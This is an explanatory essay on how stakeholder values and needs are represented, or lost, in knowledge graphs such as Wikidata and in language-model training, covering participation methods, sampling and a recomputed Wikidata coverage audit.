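# Representing human values and stakeholder needs in knowledge graphs and language models

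## Knowledge graphs, language models and the points where people's values enter

Knowledge graphs and large language models are two ways of storing what people have written or recorded so that a computer can use it. A knowledge graph is a database of statements that link things by named relations, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots use one or the other, and often both.

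Knowledge graphs and language models both depend on human decisions about which things deserve an entry, which web pages count as good text, and which of two answers is better. Software now does most of the work between these decisions. The people who make them are few compared with the system's stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses it, appears in its data or is affected by its outputs. Representation here concerns whether the stakeholders' values and needs reach the finished system in a form they would recognise.

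### From one triple to a graph

The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a statement with a subject, a relation (also called a predicate or property) and an object. In "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw", Marie Curie and Warsaw are entities, the things that the graph describes. A second triple, "Warsaw, capital of, Poland", connects to the first because both contain the entity Warsaw. With enough triples, a program can follow these links to work out, for example, which physicists were born in capital cities.

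*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph partly by its purpose, which is to gather and convey knowledge about the real world, though it acknowledges that the definition remains contentious. The term dates back to at least 1972, but its current use began when Google announced its own knowledge graph in 2012.

A knowledge graph can still be used when facts are missing, because it just leaves out the links for them. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes the gaps hard to interpret. A missing link looks the same whether the fact is unknown, nobody looked for it, or the person concerned would rather keep it private.

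The triples in a knowledge graph follow an ontology, which lists the categories and relations the graph allows and the rules for using them. *Data Overdose?* (2025) repeats the textbook definition of an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualisation". An ontology may require the object of "born in" to be a place, so that software can reject "Marie Curie, born in, 1867". It also allows software to derive statements that nobody entered. Hogan and colleagues point out that a program can conclude that Santiago is a city from the statements that Santiago is the capital of Chile and that all capitals are cities.

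A bad rule in an ontology does more harm than a wrong triple because it misdescribes every entity of its kind, not just one. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) counts ontology creation as a source of bias because people mostly write the rules by hand, and the rules reflect their "opinions, motivations, and personal choices". The word "shared" in the textbook definition of an ontology is doubtful because the people who write an ontology more or less share its view of the world, but the people it classifies may never have seen it.

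### Wikidata and its contributors

The main public example is Wikidata, launched in 2012 by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. It had about 119 million entries in October 2025, and around 24,000 volunteers were adding to it each month, according to *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), an announcement from Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops the software. Anyone may edit Wikidata. Contributors enter data, such as the population of Rome, and also control the ontology, deciding for example whether "population" should exist as a property.

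Wikidata handles disagreement better than most databases do. If two sources give different populations for Rome, editors can record both figures, each with a date and a reference, and mark one as preferred. They can also record that a value is unknown, which makes missing data less ambiguous. However, a disagreement appears in Wikidata only if editors have entered the conflicting values.

Bots, programs that make repetitive edits, do much of the data entry in Wikidata and need the community's approval before they run. *Talking Wikidata* (2024) counts 399 of them, with about 100 active in any month, and earlier research cited in *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) found that bots together have the highest edit count. Bots often copy from Wikipedia, and Farda Sarbas (2024), in a dissertation on diversity in Wikidata, concludes that the sources behind their edits vary little. A subject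 that Wikipedia's editors neglected is therefore less likely to have a good entry in Wikidata.

Other graphs extract their statements from text. DBpedia and YAGO, for instance, take theirs from Wikipedia, largely from the summary boxes beside its articles. Kau, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Combining Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* that volunteer projects require a lot of labour, and that a graph built from text has the same limits as that text.

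### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give the actual next tokens a higher probability. The model learns facts and opinions from patterns in the text, without anyone entering them directly, and a view that appears often influences it more than one that appears rarely.

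*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models with public documentation were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. No team could read that much text, so programs select it. For their own collection of about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors, filtered out toxic passages and removed personal information. Few people would object to these steps, but a toxicity filter applies somebody's idea of what is toxic to billions of sentences that no person will check.

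A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. People write these examples or instruct other models to write them. Whoever writes them sets the model's tone, the usual length of its answers and when it refuses.

Comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, so developers also collect people's choices between answers. An annotator, a person who labels, rates or ranks material for training or testing, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers combine many such choices into a preference dataset and use it to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts, as a single number, how much people will like an answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores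 them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. (Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so people's preferences matter less.) The annotators' choices therefore shape how the language model responds to prompts that none of them saw. Because the score is a single number, it cannot show that two groups of people liked different answers.

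Developers also train models to follow written rules. A model specification states how a model should behave; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Often, a model compares draft answers with the rules, and developers train on its corrections or grades. People then express their judgment in one document rather than in thousands of small choices. Fewer people write the document, but outsiders can read it and object to a particular sentence, which they can hardly do with a reward model.

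### How graphs and models feed each other

Knowledge graphs can supply language models with facts. In the simplest of several methods that Kau and colleagues describe, software looks up the triples relevant to a question and places them before it in the prompt, so that the model can answer from the graph as well as from its parameters. Wikimedia Deutschland opened a service of this kind for Wikidata in October 2025, starting with English, French and Arabic. It converts statements into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar meanings lie close together, which a developer's program can search in ordinary language. Some of Wikidata's triples are also used in pretraining, rewritten as text in Common Corpus. Graphs are particularly useful for obscure subjects because they can store a fact reliably however rarely its subject is mentioned elsewhere. The models that Pan and colleagues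 surveyed in 2023 recalled facts about rarely mentioned entities much less well than facts about famous ones.

Language models now also build knowledge graphs. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system of the same name that has run in production since May 2025 and has extracted 19 million facts from over nine million Wikipedia pages. The system runs when a page changes. For a singer's page, it selects the properties in the ontology that suit a person, lists them in a prompt and has a language model find their values in the text, such as "5 ft 11 in" for height. A second language model checks whether the page supports each value. Another component then puts the values into standard form, ranks competing ones and passes the best on to the graph. Human auditors sample about 2,000 triples a week.

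Khorshidi and colleagues report that 98.8 percent of the facts ODKE+ extracts are correct. This precision is good, but it does not account for facts the system never looked for. ODKE+ covers 195 properties and ranks them for each type of entity, partly by how often the graph already uses them. This is sensible because common properties serve the most queries, but it also makes the system less likely to add kinds of facts that few entries have so far. The paper does not measure this effect.

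Models have begun to draft the ontologies as well. Bian's (2025) survey, *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction*, reports that the drafts approach the quality of junior human modellers' work, and describes pipelines in which experts step in only at critical checkpoints. *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a largely automated project. Each language model extracted triples from a body of legal text using an ontology it had generated itself, and the resulting graphs contained 1.1 to 2.1 million triples. The prompts included the ontology's constraints, but no formal check enforced them afterwards. A later step merged near-duplicate entities and relations, which made the graphs far more compact. Merging involves a judgment about which differences matter. Hypothetically, a program that merged "tenant" with "occupant" would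 erase a distinction that might affect whether someone can stay in their home.

Knowledge graphs and language models can feed into each other in a loop. A model extracts facts from Wikipedia to fill a graph, the graph supplies facts to another model, and that model helps write the next text or ontology. An omission or ill-fitting category can pass through this loop repeatedly, each time appearing in more places that seem to confirm one another.

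### Values, preferences and needs

A woman comes late to her office canteen and finds two dishes left, a chicken korma and a beef stew. She believes killing animals for food is wrong, but she is hungry and has a meeting at two. She takes the korma because it smells better. She also has an undiagnosed almond allergy, and the sauce contains ground almonds.

Her concern for animals is a value, something a person considers important for its own sake and uses to judge options. Her choice of korma over stew is a preference, a ranking of particular options, and this one expresses none of her values. Food without almonds is a need, something a stakeholder requires to use a system or avoid being harmed by it, whether or not they have stated it. A canteen that planned its menu from till records would cook more korma, and could sincerely describe this as listening to its customers, even though the till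 records only the sale and not the value or the need.

Preference datasets are cheap to collect and easy to count, but people's values and needs have to be inferred from them or sought in some other way. Asking about needs directly reveals only the needs of the people who are asked. *Identifying and Consolidating Knowledge Engineering Requirements* (Allen, Ilievski and Joshi, 2023) sets out the needs of four kinds of stakeholder in knowledge systems: people who look things up, software engineers, data scientists and knowledge engineers. All four use or build the system. The list leaves out the people whom entries describe, whose main need may be for an entry to be correct or not to exist.

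### Where representation fails

From start to finish, the work has seven steps, and somebody's judgment enters at each.

| Step | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to ask | Which groups count as stakeholders, and how much say each gets |
| Building the graph | Which categories and relations exist, and which facts to look for |
| Selecting text | Which sources to collect, and what the filters remove |
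| Collecting judgments | Who annotates, what they see and what replies they may give |
| Training | How to combine judgments that conflict |
| Writing rules | Who drafts the model specification, and who can change it |
| Testing | Which questions to ask, and whose verdict counts |

People may be left out at any of these steps. Suppose a midwife has delivered half the children in her district, but no newspaper or website has ever mentioned her. A program that fills a graph from Wikipedia will omit her because she has no page, and an auditor checking the finished graph will find no error.

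Other people are represented, but in categories they reject. A Deaf man may regard deafness as belonging to a community with its own language. If the ontology can record deafness only as a "medical condition", his entry will pass every automatic check even though it contains a claim about him that he denies.

Sometimes none of the options is what a person wants. Suppose an annotator must choose between two answers to a question about an ageing mother, one recommending a care home and the other a paid carer. In his family, the mother would move in with her children. He picks the carer, and the dataset records a preference for paid care that he doesn't hold.

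Finally, people may take part and say exactly what they mean, but still be outvoted. Suppose ten annotators judge a joke about a small religious group. Nine find it harmless, but the tenth, who belongs to the group, finds it degrading. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the joke enters the training data as harmless, and her objection is lost unless someone has also stored the individual votes.

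## Choosing whose values count and how much say people get

Suppose a city housing office wants a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs and evictions, using a knowledge graph of buildings, landlords and past complaints. The office has to decide whom to consult and what their input can change before anyone defines a category or labels an answer.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

Nearly everyone in the city is a stakeholder in a public chatbot, so the office needs some way to tell them apart. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, sort people by their distance from the system. Primary stakeholders, such as users, feel its effects clearly and directly. Secondary stakeholders influence AI systems without any direct agreement about them, like a moderator whose forum becomes training data. Designers also use the term "indirect stakeholders"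 for people who are affected by a system but never use it.

What each person knows matters more than distance when choosing whom to ask. Tenants who use the chatbot know what they needed when they opened it and whether the answer helped. People in the graph know whether their entries are true. For example, a landlord with twelve recorded complaints may be the only person who knows that eleven of them concern the previous owner. Someone who never uses the chatbot may know about a drawback that usage logs don't record, such as the office closing its telephone line the month the chatbot launched.

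Annotators know where the instructions fail because they see the cases that fit no label. They may also realise what a task is for before anyone tells them. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a worker who had labelled images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and stopped when a job required her to tag photographs of border crossings.

Domain experts know rules and consequences that a single case doesn't reveal, and front-line staff often do too. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which the scores alone produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in how often calls led to further investigation. Workers who looked at each case as a whole and allowed for the tool's weaknesses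 cut the disparity to 9 percent.

Experts are also the easiest people to reach, so projects tend to let them stand in for everyone else. Allegheny County wrote that it had sought "input from the community" through meetings, six of them specific to the project. Pandey and Saxena compared this with the county's own evaluation, which listed the outside stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the 22 documents that Pandey and Saxena read for their three case studies. Other researchers did talk to affected families, and heard them object to the treatment of poverty as a sign of risk. No county document records that objection, even to reject it. (A parent may have spoken at a meeting without anyone writing it down, but an objection that nobody recorded is unlikely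 to have changed much.)

Convenience often influences whose values are included. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. One admitted starting "with the people we could easily contact" and leaving out the groups the project most wanted to benefit.

Even a complete list of groups can be too coarse. "Tenants" includes both someone with a lifetime tenancy and someone who rents a sofa without a contract, who want different things from a chatbot that reports to the city. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that any group can be split further and that asking every individual is usually impossible. They suggest grouping people by what they value and revising the groups as the project team learns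 more. This is sensible but somewhat circular, since the team has to ask people what they value before it can group them.

A project can at least say whom it picked. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal register of algorithms, names three groups (municipal staff, the ombudsman and civil society organisations). In a few sentences, it explains why it chose them and says it left out the system's developers because its subject was the register. Readers can also see that the ombudsman and the organisations are there to speak for citizens, who are not on the list themselves.

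### Picking participants, and the trouble with small groups

A representative sample gives everyone in a population a known chance of selection, or at least matches the population on traits such as age and income. It suits questions about what the public as a whole would accept. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic had about 1,000 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography, vote on principles for a model.

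A sample of that size says a lot about the majority and almost nothing about a small group. The margin of error is the distance from the survey's figure within which the true figure will lie about 19 times in 20. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* say yes, it is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If opinion is evenly split, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 1 percent of the public will have about 10 people in the survey, and the margin for those 10 is 31 points. If five of them say yes, the true share in the group could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

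Reducing the group's margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 of its members, and a random sample would need about 38,500 people to include that many. Organisers usually oversample instead, recruiting the 385 directly in addition to the general sample. When they report a figure for the whole public, they weight these answers back down to 1 percent. Oversampling therefore shows accurately what a minority thinks without giving it more influence over the total. Whether to give it more influence is a separate decision. Oversampling also requires somebody to judge in advance who is most affected and then find them, which is difficult when those people rent without a contract and don't want to be on a list.

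In selection by lot, organisers normally draw a small group at random, give its members time and information, and let them argue. Surveys instead record what people think before they have heard much about a question, and Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public judges competing proposals. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and national governments, to control the speed of AI development. An assembly is more likely than a survey to miss small minorities because it includes fewer people. In an assembly of 100 people drawn purely at random, the chance that nobody comes from a group making up 1 percent of the public is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Organisers can reserve a seat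 for such a group, but one person then has to speak for all of its members.

Open calls let anyone join and are good at finding rare knowledge. The Masakhane community, which works on language technology for African languages, set no entry requirements and attracted over 400 participants from more than 20 countries. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that its members produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests) for machine translation, covering 39 African languages. A random sample of the public would not have produced these. But percentages from an open call are not reliable estimates for a population, because participants choose themselves. The paper observes that the worst-off typically miss out, including people with low literacy, little free time or the wrong contacts.

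In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, the project leads chose the participants, often based on what they presumed about people's backgrounds. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends".

### From being consulted to holding a veto

People who take part can still have very little influence. Delgado and colleagues divide participation into four degrees, which would look roughly like this in the housing office:

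| Degree | What participants do | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences among options that others have set | Tenants pick the better of two answers about a broken boiler |
| Include | Discuss options that others have set | Tenants and staff debate three proposed lists of complaint categories |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Tenants write the categories together with staff |
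| Own | Decide the outcome and how to reach it | A tenants' union runs the project and decides whether to launch |

A veto is hard to place on this scale because it lets its holder block decisions but not initiate them. A tenants' group with a veto could block the chatbot and still have no way to get a boiler repaired.

Delgado and colleagues found that most projects stayed near the top of the table. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the model, for example its inputs or decision threshold. Sixty-eight projects drew out preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. No project let participants rule out AI altogether. This partly reflects the sample, since a collection of papers about AI design would rarely include a project that ended without an AI system. *To Build or Not to Build?*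 (2026) lists stakeholder feedback among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, and counts both invited consultation and resistance by employees and affected communities as feedback.

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, including only those with a documented way for people to influence decisions. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in model training in 16, and in model development in 9. This newer collection looks more encouraging than that of Delgado and colleagues, but its selection rule excludes many of the weak cases they counted. In both collections, participation rarely extends to the model itself.

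Suresh and colleagues argue that large general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much say people can have in them. They class the usual method, in which annotators compare pairs of answers, as consultation in every respect. Public votes on a model's rules go a little further, but voters have no say in which data the model learns from or where companies deploy it, and they cannot be sure that their votes changed its behaviour. Suresh and colleagues argue that the ceiling exists because the companies that control these models have little incentive to share that control, and because the models are meant to work everywhere, while people know most about their own circumstances. For example, a teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clear intentions.

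As a remedy, they propose adding two layers above the general model, or "foundation". The "subfloor" holds shared data, audits and rules for one field, and is controlled by bodies such as unions, charities or local governments. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place. In their medical example, patient organisations collect recordings of their communities' dialects to improve a shared speech-to-text model, and each clinic then decides with its patients whether to let software transcribe appointments. This gives decisions to people who have relevant knowledge and can realistically refuse. However, the examples are hypothetical, and a field-specific model still inherits faults from the general model that its users cannot correct unless the developer cooperates.

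Legal power can give the public more say, within limits. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider a civilian privacy commission's recommendation before it approves new surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. This gives the public much more power than Allegheny's meetings did, but the council may still disregard the commission's advice. Pandey and Saxena report that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and that a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's office of withholding documents the volunteers had requested. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but exempts emergencies and lets the police define them.

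### What people say when researchers ask them

Two recent studies asked people directly about values and consent. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for about an hour each about their experience with AI, their frustrations and the future they wanted. They arranged the answers on a ladder with three rungs, each dependent on the one before: knowing what one is contributing to, agreeing to it, and being able to shape the result.

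Few of the data workers had much say in how they contributed. A volunteer moderator knew that companies trained models on her forum, but could refuse only by leaving a community she cared about. A paid content moderator had agreed to work that the company described as slightly challenging, and then had to watch violent footage from the war in her home country. An expert who labelled mental health material for a company was much happier, partly because she could turn down sessions that were too distressing. Several practitioners wanted to ask for consent but couldn't see how to reach everyone whose public posts were in a dataset.

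In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) started from people's own use of language models. Twelve academics kept a diary for two weeks, recording each time a model's answer did not fit, what they did about it and how it ended. Each then joined one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours. The facilitators asked what had happened, why it mattered and which value was at stake, and deliberately offered no list of values to choose from. Later, the participants picked images as metaphors for how they wanted to deal with the model, and sketched controls for it.

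The diaries recorded invented references, overconfident bug fixes and subtler problems. One participant asked for literature on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another, planning research on mental health, objected when a model criticised her design for not involving people in the middle of a crisis. A like or dislike button would have recorded both as bad answers. The discussion connected them to things the participants cared about, such as research integrity and care for the people they study. The proposed controls included a world map showing where an answer's material came from and a daily limit on use. Some participants thought the right response was not to use the model.

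Both studies are small, and their recruitment favoured people close to research. Arzberger and colleagues found participants through personal academic networks. Ajmani and colleagues admitted only people who had recently been AI researchers, developers, advocates or data contributors, which excluded people who were only affected by a system. The studies show that people can state values and needs that a choice between two answers would miss, but neither tested whether a system built on those statements would serve people better.

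### The case against relying on participation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses a consultation to make a finished decision look democratic. They note that once cities require workshops for planning permission, the workshops can become performances. A practitioner interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said that "participatory" often meant two hours, and that two hours was better than nothing. This defence is fair for small design choices, such as where to put a button, but less convincing when an agency can later cite the two hours as the community's consent. Pandey and Saxena regard that as worse than simply failing to listen. Sloane and colleagues would keep short consultations but design each for its setting, and reserve the language of justice for long partnerships.

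Organisations can also use participation to get free labour. Sloane and colleagues count as participants the people whose photographs, clicks and corrections improve machine learning systems, usually without pay or consent. They ask organisations to pay these people, seek their consent and let them opt out. Birhane and colleagues worry that even a project run by its own community can end up serving others. For example, companies with more data and computing power could turn Masakhane's work into products that bring little benefit to speakers of the languages it covers. Payment alone does not prevent this, because it doesn't give people control over what happens next. Control over the data might, which is why Māori organisers in New Zealand kept 300 hours of recorded speech from companies.

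One reasonable argument is that experts and accountable developers should make the decisions. Even if most tenants believe that a landlord can change the locks when the rent is late, that does not make it lawful. Most people do not have time to learn enough to judge a technical system, a burden Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators can fine developers and voters can remove a council, but workshop participants are not accountable to anyone. Birhane and colleagues partly accept this point about accountability, saying that participation run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force.

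But expertise settles questions of fact, and many of these choices are not factual. Allegheny's outside ethical reviewers found serious ethical problems in not using the most accurate measure of risk. According to Pandey and Saxena, the reviewers never asked whether a county ought to count signs of poverty against a family. Accountability is also limited, because it protects only the people to whom someone is accountable. Suresh and colleagues argue that technology companies answer mainly to shareholders and deny liability for what others do with their products. Suresh and colleagues respect developers' expertise and object only to developers having sole control over what goes into the foundation. On this view, the lawyer should decide whether the chatbot states eviction law correctly, and tenants should have a say in whether it passes their questions on to landlords.

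The most serious difficulty is that a fair process can still lead to a harmful decision. Suppose 95 percent of a sample of 1,000 people approve of a policy that all ten members of a small group find degrading. The policy passes, and it would still pass if the group were oversampled, because weighting returns the group to 1 percent of the total. Herrmann and colleagues criticise an established method for handling conflicts between values on these grounds, saying that it pools everyone's responses and ignores differences in power.

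A similar thing can happen to a group that is in the majority, as Black residents are in Detroit. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's council that the city was using facial recognition against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member justified his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena interpret this to mean that the council treated a claim about injustice as a preference that other preferences could outweigh.

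One protection is to fix certain rights before any vote, so that no level of support can override them. Another is to publish each group's answers separately, which is easy and at least makes the harm visible. Requiring broad agreement stops a bare majority from imposing its view, but it leaves the hardest questions unresolved. Anthropic kept only the principles on which its participants largely agreed and dropped contested ones, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. The developer must then settle those, openly or by default. A veto for the people who bear the harm is stronger, but someone has to decide who qualifies. In the housing graph, for example, some landlords would want to veto the record of complaints.

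### What to write down first

It is easy to redefine "the community" once the answers are in, so a project should record its choices before it collects anything. Mushkani's minimum is the stage of the work, the groups taking part, the decisions they can influence and the mechanism that turns their input into a decision. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a method for auditing AI projects, adds how often the project will repeat the exercise and what limits of time and money it faces. With the problems above in mind, the housing office should write down:

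- which groups it will ask and which it will leave out, with a reason for each, so that people renting without a contract appear on one list or the other;
- how it will recruit, and how many people it expects from the smallest group whose answers it needs to know;
- which decisions are still open, and which it has already made, for example by signing a contract with a supplier;
- who will turn the answers into decisions, by what rule, and who can overrule them;
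- which harms it will not accept, however many people approve;
- what it will pay, how people can withdraw, and who may reuse what they contribute;
- when it will ask again, and from what budget;
- what finding would make it drop the chatbot. If it can't name one, it is only asking people how to build the chatbot, and it should tell them so.

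## Checking a knowledge graph for missing and distorted groups

The housing office's chatbot would probably draw on a graph that already exists, so the office needs to find out whom that graph leaves out or describes badly. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) reviews 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs, meaning systematic and unfair differences in how a graph represents social groups. It organizes the findings by stage in a graph's life, from people entering statements to programs later guessing new ones.

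### How bias gets in

Most of the volunteers behind Wikidata and DBpedia are white men who write about what they know. They may also disagree about what is true. When Gianluca Demartini asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain, their answers varied widely. He suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds. Recording backgrounds would be awkward on a site where many people edit under pseudonyms.

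People who design an ontology make political choices, such as how many spouses a person may have, or whether somebody counts as a terrorist or a protester. Leaving out a category can hide a problem. Geller and Kollapally, whose work Kraft and Usbeck review, found that gaps in medical ontologies led to under-reporting of race-specific incidents.

Automatic extraction adds its own errors. A program has to recognise a name before it can record anything about the person, and some groups' names are missed more often. Mehrabi and colleagues put names from 139 years of census data into simple sentences about going to school, and the widely used program CoreNLP made more mistakes with women's names than with men's. Mishra and colleagues found that several such programs did worse on average with non-white names. An overall accuracy figure, like the 98.8 percent precision of Apple's ODKE+, would not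 show whether the errors fall mainly on particular groups.

Even a perfect extractor would reproduce the bias in what people choose to write down. People mostly write about what seems unusual to them and rarely mention, for example, that a banana is yellow, so how often a fact appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is in the world.

### An audit of 6.5 million people

The most detailed recent check of the finished graph comes from Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, who downloaded records of 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026. Kronk compared groups by their disparity ratio:

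$$\text{disparity ratio} = \frac{\text{group's share in the graph}}{\text{group's share in the baseline}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match. Kronk classifies any ratio below 0.5 or above 2 as severe. Women make up 28.71 percent of the people with a stated gender. Against a baseline of 50 percent, their ratio is 28.71 / 50 = 0.57, a moderate shortfall.

Some of the ratios that Kronk prints do not follow from the printed shares, so the table below recomputes them.

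| Group | Share in Wikidata | Baseline | Recomputed ratio | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, among people with a stated gender | 28.71% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Western Europe and North America, among citizenship statements | 53% | 14% | 3.8 | 5.50 |
| Rural, among birthplaces that Kronk could classify | 2.48% | 27.4% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Urban, among the same birthplaces | 97.52% | 72.6% | 1.34 | 1.34 |

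The corrections don't change which groups count as severely over- or under-represented, but 3.8 is a good deal less dramatic than 5.5.

The share of women varies widely by occupation. Women are 11.20 percent of the physicists, 50.15 percent of the opera singers and 81.40 percent of the nurses. Language coverage is also uneven. Wikidata has an English description for 88.1 percent of the people, a Hindi one for 8.4 percent and a Swahili one for 1.8 percent. Readers use these short descriptions to tell apart people with the same name, so a Swahili speaker will usually have to rely on descriptions in another language.

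Kronk's audit may not cover everyone in Wikidata. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, counted 10.2 million people there in October 2022, far more than Kronk found almost four years later, and Kronk doesn't explain the difference. Every person in Kronk's data has an English label, so the download may have skipped people without one. If it did, the audit missed many of the people English-speaking editors had neglected, and the true imbalance between regions is probably larger than Kronk found.

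### Missing statements and missing groups

A group can look small in a graph because few of its members have entries, or because their entries do not record that they belong to it. These faults need different repairs, so it helps to calculate how much the group's count could change if the missing membership information were filled in.

Missing gender entries alone don't explain why women make up less than half of the people in Kronk's data. About 80 percent of the people have a stated gender, and even if all the others were women, women would make up about 43 percent of the total.

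The rural figure is much weaker. Almost 64 percent of the people have no stated birthplace. Another 508,270 have a birthplace that Kronk could not classify as urban or rural, often because Wikidata has no coordinates for it, and villages are more likely than cities to lack coordinates. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the rural share of stated birthplaces would be 23.6 percent, not far below the baseline of 27.4. Kronk also classified places by a single modern map, so a village that has since become a suburb may count as urban. The 2.48 percent figure is therefore evidence that software has trouble finding rural people in Wikidata, not of how many are there. Kronk recommends adding coordinates to the entries for villages and small towns, which would make the count more accurate but would not add rural people to Wikidata.

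Statisticians classify missing data by what the blanks depend on. Data are missing completely at random if the blanks fall as if by the toss of a coin. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the blanks depend only on things the data do record, such as how many editions of Wikipedia have an article on the person. They are missing not at random if the blanks depend on the missing value itself. Kronk's tests ruled out the coin toss for every property. Gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation looked missing at random, while sexual orientation and ethnicity looked missing not at random. (No test can prove this, since it would need the values that are missing.)

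Sexual orientation shows how much the distinction matters. Only 15,240 people, or 0.23 percent, have a statement about it, and 75.5 percent of those are not heterosexual, compared with about 12 percent in the Ipsos surveys that Kronk used as a baseline. This suggests that people who are not heterosexual are over-represented, but editors rarely record that somebody is heterosexual because they take it for granted. Kronk therefore repeated the calculation with everyone unlabelled counted as heterosexual. The share fell to 0.15 percent, which gives a ratio to the baseline of about 0.01 (Kronk prints 0.02). The result is either a sixfold excess or a shortage of about eightyfold, depending on how unlabelled people are counted.

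Ethnicity is stated for 1.20 percent of people, and there is no obvious default for the rest. African Americans are the largest group among those with a statement, at 22.4 percent, but this share only reflects whom editors choose to label. Kronk rightly draws no conclusion about which ethnic groups are under-represented.

The housing office could make the same mistake with complaints. A building without any may have a good landlord, or its tenants may be afraid that complaining will get them evicted, in which case the worst landlords would have the fewest complaints on record.

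An entry can also contain very little, which a count of entries would miss. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites a comparison in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western ones.

### Gaps that editors should leave open

Adding a living person's sexual orientation, ethnicity or gender history to a knowledge graph violates their privacy if they have not chosen to make it public, or if the editor guessed it from a name, a photograph or a partner. An interview that mentions such a fact reaches the people who read it, but a triple lets anyone list every person in a city who shares that fact, including a government that punishes them for it. Software that predicts these facts makes such guesses about many more people, and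 will sometimes be wrong about people who then have to deny it.

Kronk acknowledges that privacy limits audits of gender and sexual diversity. An anonymous survey could estimate a group's share without labeling any individual. A low completion rate for properties that record gender or sexuality may just mean that editors left them blank to protect people's privacy.

Publicly known facts can still end up in the wrong category. Wikidata currently records trans women and trans men separately from "female" and "male". A trans woman who regards herself simply as a woman would not count towards the 28.71 percent, even if an editor had checked her entry carefully.

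### Whom to compare the graph with

Every disparity ratio depends on the chosen baseline. Comparing the graph with the world's population shows which groups are missing, but some of these gaps long predate Wikidata. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, published an opinion piece on whether equal numbers of men and women were possible or even desirable, given how unequal history has been. Editors cannot change, for example, the share of women among Catholic priests, which is 0.00 percent in Kronk's data.

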